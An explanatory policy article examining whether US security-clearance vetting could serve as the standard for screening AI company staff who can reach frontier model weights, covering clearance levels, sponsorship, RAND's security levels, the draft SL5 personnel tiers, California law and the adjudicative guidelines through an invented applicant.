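# Security clearances as the upper limit of vetting people who can reach AI model weights

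## What a security clearance is and why it is proposed for people who can reach AI weights

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. Officials investigate the person's past, decide whether the record supports trusting them, and keep checking for as long as they hold the clearance. The American system took shape in the early 1950s, with forerunners in the Second World War. About 4.2 million people held a US clearance in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Some writers on AI policy now propose vetting of similar depth for the far smaller group of employees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic who can reach the weights of the most capable AI models.

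### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers start with a structure called the architecture, run huge amounts of data through it, and adjust the numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it by training it further.

Weights attract thieves because they contain the results of all the expensive work of making a model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the data and engineering tricks. Instead of having to reproduce all this, a thief needs only the architecture, which RAND thinks might be inferred from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that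 language models process).

A company cannot control a stolen copy of its model. When customers use the model over the internet, the company can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. A thief can run the copy on other machines without those controls and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Because the company still has the original, it may not notice the theft. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had "irreversibly leaked", and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

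State secrets share this property, which is why clearances are a natural comparison. But weights are bulkier than most secrets. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so nobody can memorize it, whereas an engineer could memorize the architecture. Getting it out takes a network connection or a storage device, both of which a defender can monitor. Weights also differ in how few people need to read them. Most work at an AI company involves using a model, and RAND notes that most of those uses do not require read access to the full weights.

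Proposals to vet staff are meant to guard against insiders, people who misuse access that their organisation properly gave them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee who had been arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. Neither case is known to have involved weights, but both show that others have reason to recruit or plant people inside these companies.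 In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it expected to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

### Levels, eligibility and access

The US government sorts classified information by the harm its disclosure would do. Disclosing Confidential information would cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is named for the highest level it gives access to, and the level a person needs depends on the information their job requires. The government's page on its current reforms, *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, says more generally that how much vetting someone gets depends on the risk and sensitivity of the position.

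The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons and their materials, has its own clearances, called L and Q. It calls each one an access authorization, which *10 C.F.R. § 1016.3* defines as an administrative determination that someone is eligible for access to Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. The department explained in an older guide for applicants that it needs separate terms because it grants access to special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, as well as to that data. The nuclear system is a closer precedent for AI than the ordinary one because it vets people for access to a dangerous thing as well as to information about it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, also uses L and Q, and the table follows its rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, for what each gives access to. The last column comes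 from GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress.

| Designation | What it opens | Depth of investigation under current reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Information whose disclosure would cause damage | Moderate Tier |
| Secret | Information whose disclosure would cause serious damage | Moderate Tier |
| Top Secret | Information whose disclosure would cause exceptionally grave damage | High Tier |
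| L | Confidential Restricted Data; other classified information up to Secret | Moderate Tier |
| Q | Restricted Data up to Secret; other classified information up to Secret | High Tier |

High Tier replaced Tier 5, the name older documents use for the Top Secret background check. Under the regulator's rule, a person with a Q clearance has no access to material marked Top Secret, yet goes through an investigation as deep as the one for Top Secret. The depth of vetting can therefore depend on how dangerous the material is, regardless of its classification. This matters for AI weights because those a private company trains for its own products are ordinarily not classified.

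A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but the Congressional Research Service notes that access also requires a need to know, so an eligible person gets only the information the job requires. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a RAND guide for applicants, adds that the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and complete any required security briefing. If that person later moves to a job without classified work, the clearance may become inactive while the eligibility stays valid for a set period. An AI company that applied the same distinction could refuse a vetted engineer the weights of any model she did not work on, and even the weights of her own model if she could do her work without reading them.

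People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A sponsor has to request it, and the government investigates a person only after they have been offered a position that requires one. A private contractor can start the process by telling the agency it works for that an employee needs access to classified material, but the agency decides whether to go ahead. If an AI company wanted clearances for the staff around its weights, those staff would have no sponsor unless they also did classified work for an agency, and the government would not consider them to need one. Proposals in this area therefore either bring the weights, or the people near them, into the government's own system, or have the company copy the government's method, with or without official help, to vet staff to the same level without giving them clearances.

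### The four stages

GAO describes the clearance process as initiation, investigation, adjudication and continuous vetting. Walsh and colleagues count up to six steps because they list the questionnaire and an early screening separately.

At initiation, the sponsor establishes that the position needs access and normally makes a conditional job offer. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire and, if the position requires it, gives fingerprints. After an initial screening, the candidate may receive a preliminary determination, which is an early decision based on partial checks that lets them start work before the full process ends.

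Investigators check the candidate's answers against records and interviews, but they do not decide whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, and about two dozen other agencies, including the CIA, can conduct their own.

Adjudication is the decision to grant or deny eligibility. A federal employee, never a contractor, makes it by weighing the file against 13 published guidelines. The sponsoring agency is generally responsible for this decision. Because so much of the cleared workforce belongs to the Defense Department, DCSA, which is part of that department, says it is responsible for 85 percent of clearance decisions.

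The government keeps vetting people after it clears them. Under the older rules, it reinvestigated Top Secret holders at least once every five years. Continuous vetting is replacing that cycle with automated record checks, which alert the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) when something of concern turns up in a cleared person's background.

In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed more than 2.6 million background investigations and about 723,000 adjudications. Many of the investigations were for government jobs that don't involve classified information. DCSA had about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting, by its own count in *Personnel Vetting (PV)*.

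### Clearance vetting as an upper limit

Those numbers make the system a useful benchmark. A few organisations check people more thoroughly than DCSA does, but it is difficult to name another routine process that checks as many people as thoroughly. The system also has a long record, including failures. The cleared workforce is therefore the best place to look for evidence of how much vetting could do for AI weights.

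A model hub, a website from which people download weights, might ask applicants to prove who they are or which university employs them before it releases a restricted model. A clearance investigation establishes identity and employment too, but also examines finances, foreign ties, past conduct and much else. A trained adjudicator reviews the results, and checks continue afterwards. Anyone who could pass all of that and still leak could also pass the hub's check. By this argument, the hub should expect its approved users to leak at least as often as cleared people do, provided the two groups are otherwise alike and have similar reasons and opportunities to leak. The same reasoning applies to a company that runs a commercial background check on new hires.

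The comparison depends heavily on that proviso. A hub's users have never met the people who approve them, sign no agreement backed by criminal penalties, and work on computers the hub cannot see, which suggests that they would leak more often than the comparison predicts. The argument is harder to make for staff at an AI company, who are few and well paid, and whose managers may have worked beside them for years. Those managers have evidence that a file of records does not contain, so a company that relied heavily on it could in principle judge some people better than a government investigator would. This is the weakest point in the argument. But long acquaintance helps little in judging new recruits, and a spy would try to get on well with managers.

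"Upper limit" here means a limit on how much vetting can reduce the risk of leaks, not a limit on leaks themselves. If some share of fully vetted people still betray their access, lighter vetting will not bring that share any lower.

Some vetting is stricter than an ordinary Top Secret clearance. The government sets higher standards for access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, and to special access programs, its most closely held projects. Certain intelligence and law-enforcement agencies add a polygraph, a medical examination or a psychological evaluation for particular posts. These measures cover smaller groups, and an AI company might imitate them if only a few dozen people could copy its weights. The claim that clearances are the upper limit applies to vetting that an organisation can routinely run on thousands of people.

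A clearance is a judgement about a person. It does not cover the building, network or server that holds the secret, and the US government approves facilities separately from the people who work in them. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's AI model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through them reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main store of code. OpenAI says that store does not hold its model weights. The break-in would have happened the same way if all of those employees had held Top Secret clearances.

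Such a scheme raises two questions. The first is whether AI companies could cope with the burdens, which include months of waiting and the loss of researchers who cannot be cleared, among them most people who are not US citizens. The second is whether it would prevent leaks of the weights. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists files from the National Security Agency in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted military secrets in an online chat group, had both passed the full clearance process.

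### Who proposes it and who objects

Concern about spies inside AI companies came before any specific proposal for vetting. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, circulated an internal memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. By 30 April 2025, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) had argued that a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project would need more intensive screening than the FBI's checks on the original workforce of nearly 129,000. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates to 5 June 2026, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help that agencies may offer to willing companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign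 AI Talent* (2026), published on 8 July, made the proposal closest to a clearance. It would have companies adapt the government's adjudicative guidelines for their most sensitive roles, use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, and reserve the most rigorous scrutiny for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

Most objections have come from people worried about losing talent. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go and work at a startup instead. He was objecting to the isolation of a secret site, and it is unclear how strongly the same engineers would resist a questionnaire and an interview. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report and its five-level scale of protection for weights, replied in the same article that even the top level would impose its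 extreme requirements only on small groups working directly on frontier models. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, called nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm" and preferred targeted safeguards in clearly defined sensitive areas. That brief covers foreign students and researchers in general and does not discuss weights. The Just Security article raises the same concern but favours strict vetting. It argues that an individual's contacts and conduct should decide most cases, and it opposes any rule that would bar foreign staff from frontier models outright.

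## Deciding whose access calls for clearance-level vetting

Putting everyone at an AI company through a Top Secret investigation would waste most of the effort, because most of the staff could not copy the weights. Federal agencies have the same problem with their own workforce, so they grade each job before they vet the person who will hold it.

### Grading the job first

Agencies call this procedure the Position Designation System. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a description of it by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An official reviews a position's duties to judge how much damage a person could do through misconduct in it. Possible damage to the efficiency or integrity of the government's work determines the position's risk level, and possible damage to national security determines its sensitivity level. These levels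 determine how thoroughly the holder is investigated.

A job can be sensitive without involving classified information. According to RAND's guide for applicants, agencies can seek an eligibility decision for someone in such a job as well as for someone who will handle classified information. But a clearance requires official duties that involve such information.

An AI company could copy the grading method without government help, but its grades would keep changing, because an engineer whose duties stay the same can do more damage once the company trains a stronger model. Thiergart and colleagues reserve the strictest protection for "covered models", which pass capability thresholds that the company sets itself. The company must therefore judge how dangerous its own product is, and in 2024 RAND called the assessment of large-scale risk from models a "nascent" field. Thiergart and colleagues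 would have the company review every job's grade once a year and whenever its duties change significantly.

### Five kinds of access

For most staff, Just Security recommends only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people and organisations. These employees use released products and ordinary office systems, so vetting them like intelligence officers would add cost without protecting anything.

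Staff who query an unreleased model cannot copy its weights, but they can collect enough of its answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. The answers may also include technical data that export law controls, because the internal version is usually more capable than the public one and has fewer restrictions. Just Security proposes reviewing these employees for what export rules call substantive contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there. It also proposes having the company log their questions and the model's answers, since a record of opened files would miss information that the model produces on demand.

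Just Security puts people who run the most sensitive evaluations in the same group. They deliberately draw out the answers that safeguards exist to block, to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers. They can do serious damage without access to the weights, because a single dangerous procedure, unlike the weights, is short enough to remember, so there is a case for grading them higher than Just Security does.

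A few employees can read or move a model's raw weights or switch off its safeguards. They can do more damage than any other employees, and almost every proposal reserves its deepest vetting for them.

Cloud and data-centre operators maintain the machines that models run on, but they are easy to overlook because they often work for another company. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of current AI chips don't promise protection against physical attacks, so a technician with tools and enough time alone might get at weights that software protects well. If potential damage determines the level of vetting, some of these technicians belong in the same tier as the employees who handle weights. The AI company doesn't hire them and may never see their files, so it would have to require the vetting in its contracts. Thiergart and colleagues would assign outside developers' staff to the same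 tiers as employees, and would have a vetted employee escort any vendor who enters the most protected rooms.

Outside researchers who receive a copy of the weights have more freedom than any of these people. An employee with full read access still works among colleagues on the company's machines, where activity is logged. The researcher has the copy on a university computer, where the company can neither monitor its use nor enforce its safeguards. If vetting depends on potential damage, this researcher needs at least as much as an employee who handles weights, and the company knows much less about them. The scheme of Thiergart and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring all work on a covered model's weights to stay inside the company's own protected systems. Vetting outsiders to clearance level makes sense mainly for a narrow set of models that are too dangerous to publish but impossible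 to study properly through a company's interface.

### The security levels and what they ask of staff

Most of the literature now uses RAND's five Security Levels, which describe how strong an attacker a company's defences should be able to stop. RAND wrote them in 2024 for model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends them to the techniques and design know-how that make models better. It sets a matching insight level for each weight level, and its summary gives the clearest account of what each level requires of people.

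| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | What Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask at the matching insight level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Security fundamentals |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice, and the first limits on how much any one person knows |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A formal insider-threat programme and rules for classifying data |
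| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Vetting to government standard; limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those states | The same, with the strictest division of knowledge between people |

The scale first addresses insider threats at SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal published by the Institute for Progress, Nevo wrote that a company at SL2 can hold off opportunistic professionals but has no adequate defence against a dishonest employee. He noted that Google DeepMind then planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If she was right, most had not yet reached the level that first calls for an insider-threat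 programme, and were further still from government-standard vetting.

RAND's 2024 security levels are better evidence on computer security than on personnel security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. Its main staff-related requirement at SL3 is a technical control that has employees access the weights through interfaces that resist copying.

The insights report puts more emphasis on people. An insight can be a sentence long, and it may sit in code, in a chat message and in the heads of dozens of researchers, any of whom might let it slip in conversation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying and lapses by staff as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. A company that wanted to protect its insights as strongly as its weights would therefore have to vet far more people. The report allows a company to pursue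 SL4 for weights while staying at level 2 for insights, which keeps the vetted group small but leaves the know-how open to a well-placed spy.

Thiergart and colleagues have written the most detailed personnel rules so far, in a draft published in March 2026. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants those companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft sorts every job at a company into five tiers, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Despite the similar names, all five tiers are part of SL5, so a company at SL5 would have staff in each.

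| Tier | Screening | Obligations, each tier adding to the one above it in this table |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form; repeated every 18 months | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | No additions |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Notice of travel; acceptance that sensitive operations need two people |
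| SenL-5, custodians of weights | As SenL-4; repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Thiergart and colleagues would have everyone, including people who never go near a model, fill in a private version of the questionnaire used for federal clearances. They would also rescreen an office manager almost as often as a person who can copy the weights, which is odd given how much more harm the second person could do. Just Security would keep its detailed questionnaire for the most sensitive roles, which fits the government's logic better.

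### How many people need to read the weights

Every estimate of the burden depends on the size of the top group. Nevo argues for a very small one because most uses of a model don't require read access to the full weights, a point from RAND's 2024 report. A server can take an input and return an answer while the weights stay on it. Under Nevo's 2025 proposal, employees would reach the weights through a vetted interface that caps how much data can flow out, and the few who needed more freedom would work on a network cut off from the outside world.

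The argument is convincing for product engineers, evaluators and most people who write code, but weaker for the people who make the models. Thiergart and colleagues list running the model, training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers from its internal numbers) among the activities whose systems need direct access to weights. The last three make up much of a research department's work.

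RAND proposes giving a program access to the weights without giving access to the person who wrote it. A researcher writes the code, others test it and sign it cryptographically, and it then runs in a sealed part of the network called a Weight Enclave, where nobody may type commands interactively. In principle this keeps the top group small. It also slows research, because someone whose training run has gone wrong usually wants to inspect the saved model, try something, and inspect it again. RAND does not estimate how many employees could tolerate working this way. Each exception a company grants to keep its researchers productive adds a person to the top group.

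Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 40 administer the stored weights and 400 train, fine-tune or study models from the inside. If Nevo is right, 40 people need the deepest vetting, or 2 percent of the staff. If he is wrong about the researchers, 440 do, or 22 percent. The company would then need eleven times as many investigations and have eleven times as many people who could betray it, including the researchers whom competitors most want to hire. The clearance system could easily handle either number, but the company might struggle with the larger one.

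The draft SL5 standard could put many people in the highest tier even if Nevo is right. It requires any computer with a network path to protected information to be inside a specially built room, and anyone below SenL-5, including staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time they are in the room. Researchers who work on the protected network every day but have no access to weights would therefore need either SenL-5 or a permanent escort, although the draft describes SenL-5 as a tier for weight custodians. Thiergart and colleagues call the text preliminary and invite criticism, and they will probably have to settle this point. Fewer people may need to work in the rooms if AI models take over much of the experimental work, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to happen in confined environments outside the enclaves.

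### Who can order a clearance

Once a company has decided whom it wants vetted, those people can get a real clearance only if an agency with classified work to share sponsors them.

The most direct route to a clearance is a classified contract, under which an agency can have the employees who will do the secret work investigated. The company also needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, which an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor. This route is likely to become more widely available, because the White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. But a clearance depends on having classified duties, so the staff who install and support a model on a secret network would qualify, while the team that trained the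 same model in the company's own data centre might not. A company could give its weight custodians a part in the secret work, though the agency would have to agree that they were needed.

The Energy Department offers a second route, through its L and Q access authorizations. Private organisations run most of its national laboratories, and the department vets their employees. Nevo proposed that the Defense or Energy Department lead the building of highly secure AI data centres, which the government would own and operate with companies, much as it does the laboratories. Only vetted people needed at the site could enter. He expected this to cost tens of billions of dollars. The department could sponsor staff at such a site, but L and Q authorizations exist to protect nuclear weapons information and nuclear material. For a model that involves neither, the department would need a new legal basis,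 and Thiergart and colleagues list new statutory authority among the things SL5 may require.

Nevo also wanted faster clearances for key people in the industry so that intelligence agencies could brief them on threats. Those people would actually need classified information, and they would be investigated as part of getting a clearance. But they would be selected because they need the briefings, and a security chief who receives briefings may have no access to weights.

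NSPM-11 may offer a way around sponsorship. It gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with vetting but don't have to, and the memorandum does not specify which employees the agencies would check, which records they would search, or who would decide on the result. Everything in the memorandum is subject to available funds.

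The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. There appears to be no public report so far that any agency has begun vetting a company's staff. That is weak evidence either way, since agencies could have met the order through partnerships without vetting, and intelligence agencies do not always announce what they do.

### What a company can check by itself

Without a sponsor, a company can still ask candidates for a full account of their past, interview them, call their references and search public records. The private questionnaire in the draft SL5 standard relies on sources that any employer may lawfully use. The company cannot search government records, most importantly intelligence files that might link a candidate to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of a clearance programme, but leave open whether it is enough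 for SL5.

Congress has narrowed this gap for a private industry, nuclear power. Plant operators may send employees' fingerprints through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for an FBI criminal-records check, which ordinary employers have no general right to request. Nevo cites the commission as a precedent for exempting AI companies from parts of employment law. He wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend their networks, to design the screening with DCSA.

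State law limits even the checks that a company can carry out. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer commissions a background report from an outside investigator. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, obtain written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Even when an employer does the work in-house, section 1786.53 of California's Civil Code entitles people to the public records the employer gathers about them, unless they waive that right.

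These duties are a small burden in an ordinary check, since an honest candidate already knows where they studied and worked. They become a serious obstacle when a company suspects a spy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Act can stop companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because nobody should hand a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. An agent who read the report would learn which contacts had given them away. The law therefore hinders the deep checks that a weight custodian needs more than the light checks that most staff need.

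The right to a copy also protects people from mistakes. Investigators sometimes confuse people who share a name, and an engineer who lost a job over a secret report would have no way to correct it. Just Security suggests that Congress override the procedural rules only for defined sensitive AI roles. Alternatively, under NSPM-11, the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the findings, and send the company only a recommendation. That would keep counterintelligence material from candidates without changing California law, but the company would have to act on a recommendation whose reasons neither it nor the employee could examine.

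Thiergart and colleagues have not determined whether monitoring staff after hiring is feasible in California or in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. They have also not worked out what screening would count as equivalent for staff in offices abroad, where an American investigator may have few records to search.

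## What investigators check and how the decision is made

A government investigator can search records that a company cannot, but the process starts with the applicant's account of her life. Maya, an invented researcher, trains models at an AI company and needs Top Secret access because her employer has won a classified contract. She is 34 and became a US citizen six years ago, which matters because only citizens can get a clearance. Her parents and brother live abroad, she owns shares in a friend's start-up, and she has no criminal record.

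### The questionnaire

Maya fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86). She lists her homes, jobs and schools over the past ten years, her relatives, her foreign travel, her debts, and any illegal drug use, arrests or unauthorised use of computer systems. She also signs releases that let investigators obtain records about her. Lying on the form is a federal crime.

A researcher's foreign contacts may take the longest to check. Maya must report foreign nationals with whom she has close or continuing contact and shares bonds of affection, influence, common interests or obligation, according to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). That probably includes a former labmate in Toronto with whom she still writes papers, but not someone she met once at a conference. Many AI researchers have a dozen colleagues like the labmate.

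The government is replacing the SF-86 with a Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which merges the SF-86 with two shorter forms for less sensitive jobs, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported the form's approval early that year, but DCSA began using it only in April 2026, for the updates that people already in the system file every five years. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports more than 300 completed questionnaires in the quarter that ended in June. The council, the group of agencies running the reform, wants all applicants to use the new form by September 2027. Maya would therefore almost certainly still get the SF-86. Later applicants will have to account for five years of their finances instead of seven, ClearanceJobs reports.

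### Records and interviews

Maya's sponsor first runs quick checks: it verifies her credit, identity and citizenship and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, *The Personnel Vetting Process*). If these turn up nothing, the sponsor may give her a preliminary determination and let her start work. An investigator then takes over the case.

The investigator compares Maya's answers with records from employers, universities, landlords, police forces, courts and credit bureaus. He also requests searches of other federal agencies' files. If something looks wrong, he adds checks to resolve it. For example, if Maya left a debt off the form, he might ask for bank records and interview her again.

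Next he interviews Maya, in person, by phone or by video. He goes through the questionnaire with her and asks about gaps and contradictions. She can't pass or fail this interview, because he only reports what he learns to the adjudicator, including facts in her favour.

The investigator also questions people who know the applicant. The SF-86 has space for three people who know her well, but the government may contact some references only by post. Jones, in *What Investigators Actually Ask Your SF-86 References*, describes a two-page form with nine numbered items and a return envelope, which the government expects people to complete in five minutes. Investigators interview others in person, including supervisors, colleagues and neighbours. They also look for people the applicant did not name, since she will have chosen references who like her.

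These interviews provide limited information. Neighbours may not know the applicant's name. William Henderson, a contributor to ClearanceJobs, recalled that after the government's form stopped asking for an applicant's race in the 1990s, investigators sometimes struggled to explain to neighbours whom they were asking about. Colleagues know more, and one of them might mention that Maya talks bitterly about her employer. But many former employers confirm only dates and job titles because they fear lawsuits, so an investigator may never learn that she took a copy of her last employer's code when she left.

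### What High Tier changes

Under the older rules, the government had two deep investigations. Tier 4 covered high-risk jobs without classified access, such as managing a large benefits system, and Tier 5 covered Top Secret access. The two used different forms, according to ClearanceJobs' *Differences Between Tier 4 and Tier 5 Security Clearance Investigations* (2025). According to the Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model*, High Tier combines them, which should reduce repetition such as interviewing the same references twice.

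The change probably makes little difference for someone like Maya, who has no earlier investigation. It matters more as a precedent for AI companies, because the same investigation now covers people who can do great damage without reading any secrets, as a custodian of commercial weights could.

The FBI became the first agency to win approval for investigations under the new standards in April 2026, and the council reported that only two agencies had switched by the end of June. The rest have until September 2027. The standards date from 2022, but the government's *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* has listed them as still to be posted, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare the old and new checks item by item.

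### The 13 guidelines and the whole person

The adjudicator, who has normally never met Maya, reads the finished file and applies Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy for the whole government. The Department of Energy uses the same directive to decide who may have access to nuclear material.

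The 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each one states the concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify someone and conditions that may reduce the concern. Unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, but count for less if she lost her job and is repaying them.

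Under the "whole person" rule, the adjudicator weighs all the reliable information about an applicant, favourable and unfavourable, and doesn't add up points. The adjudicator considers how serious the conduct was, how long ago and how often it happened, how old the applicant was, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. The adjudicator may grant eligibility only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, and must resolve any doubt against the applicant, whereas a criminal court gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt.

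*Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, tells applicants that no single issue automatically disqualifies them. ODNI's text is stricter in a few places. No agency may clear a current unlawful drug user, and no official can waive that rule. Agencies need a formal waiver to grant access to intelligence sources and methods, special access programs or nuclear weapons data to anyone who was sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least one, was dishonourably discharged from the military, or was found mentally incompetent by a court. Refusing to cooperate or answer truthfully also normally ends the process.

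The ban on current drug use could affect AI companies in California more than anything else on the list. Cannabis is legal there under state law but not under federal law, so Maya must report her use and stop. Walsh and colleagues note that even living with a partner who uses it can raise a concern.

An adjudicator can also approve someone whose file falls short. The approval may require extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements. The adjudicator may also accept a "deviation", such as a six-month gap in the past five years that investigators could not cover, or a missing set of employment checks. An employer that sees only "eligible" would not know which of these applied. A company copying the system could use conditions more openly, for example by letting a researcher with a troubling foreign tie work on models but not on the servers that store them.

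No dependable government-wide rate of clearance denials or revocations appears to be public. When GAO compared 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances in 2024 with agencies' own case records, it found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete, and most of the inaccurate ones were off by at least half. Even a dependable rate would be hard to interpret, because employers avoid sponsoring people who are likely to fail and some applicants withdraw when they see the questionnaire. A low denial rate could therefore mean that the system is lenient or that people it would have rejected never reached adjudication.

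### Maya's file

Most of Maya's file would take an adjudicator little time. The table covers the guidelines that could matter, and treats the others as clean.

| Guideline | What the file contains | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Parents and brother abroad; foreign co-authors | The main issue; depends on the country and on their jobs |
| Foreign preference | Second citizenship from birth | No bar by itself if she disclosed it and any foreign passport |
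| Finances | High salary, valuable shares, no debts | Favourable, because the wealth has a known legal source |
| Outside activities | Shares in a friend's start-up | Minor, unless she works for it or it has foreign ties |
| Criminal conduct | No record | Favourable, though credible evidence counts even without a charge |
| Protected information; information technology | No reported violations | Favourable, if former employers would have reported any |

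The decision on Maya's clearance depends on her relatives. According to Walsh and colleagues, there is no list of banned countries, but the adjudicator considers whether a country is known to target US citizens for secrets. If her parents are retired teachers in Canada, the adjudicator will probably spend little time on them. If they live in China and her brother works for a state laboratory, the adjudicator has to ask whether someone could threaten him to put pressure on her. Maya can point to her career, home and close friends in the United States, because the guidelines allow deep and longstanding ties there to outweigh foreign ones. But she cannot change where her family lives, and any doubt counts against her.

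The guidelines only partly cover why Maya's start-up shares matter. An adjudicator would want to know whether the start-up has foreign owners or investors, and whether Maya does any paid or unpaid work for a foreign person or organisation. Her AI company would worry more about whether the start-up competes with it and could use its weights. An American competitor is an obvious problem under the guidelines only if Maya works for it and the competitor analyses or publishes on "protected technology". A company adapting the guidelines would need to add a rule on commercial conflicts of interest.

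The financial guideline also suits the AI industry poorly. Officials wrote it for a workforce in which debt is a common weakness and sudden wealth is suspicious. Employees at a leading AI company may become rich within a few years by selling shares. Few of them need money from a foreign intelligence service, and an illicit payment would be easier to hide among millions from share sales.

In contrast, the guidelines on protected information, information technology and personal conduct transfer well. They cover misuse of a private employer's confidential information as well as of government secrets. If Maya had copied a former employer's code to a personal laptop, or broken a written commitment to an employer, an adjudicator could hold that against her. This may be the most useful information in the file of someone who will look after weights, but investigators depend on former employers to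 reveal it.

### Motives that leave no trace

The guidelines help adjudicators identify people who are careless, dishonest or open to pressure, but someone with none of these traits might still take model weights.

Suppose Maya believes that powerful AI should not be controlled by a few companies and that everyone should have the weights. This is a lawful opinion that many researchers hold. The allegiance guideline concerns espionage, terrorism and the use of force or illegal means to influence the government, and ODNI concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance". Even if Maya had argued publicly for releasing weights, an adjudicator would have little basis for treating that as a security concern. Doing so would exclude many honest people to stop the rare one who acts on the belief by releasing weights without permission.

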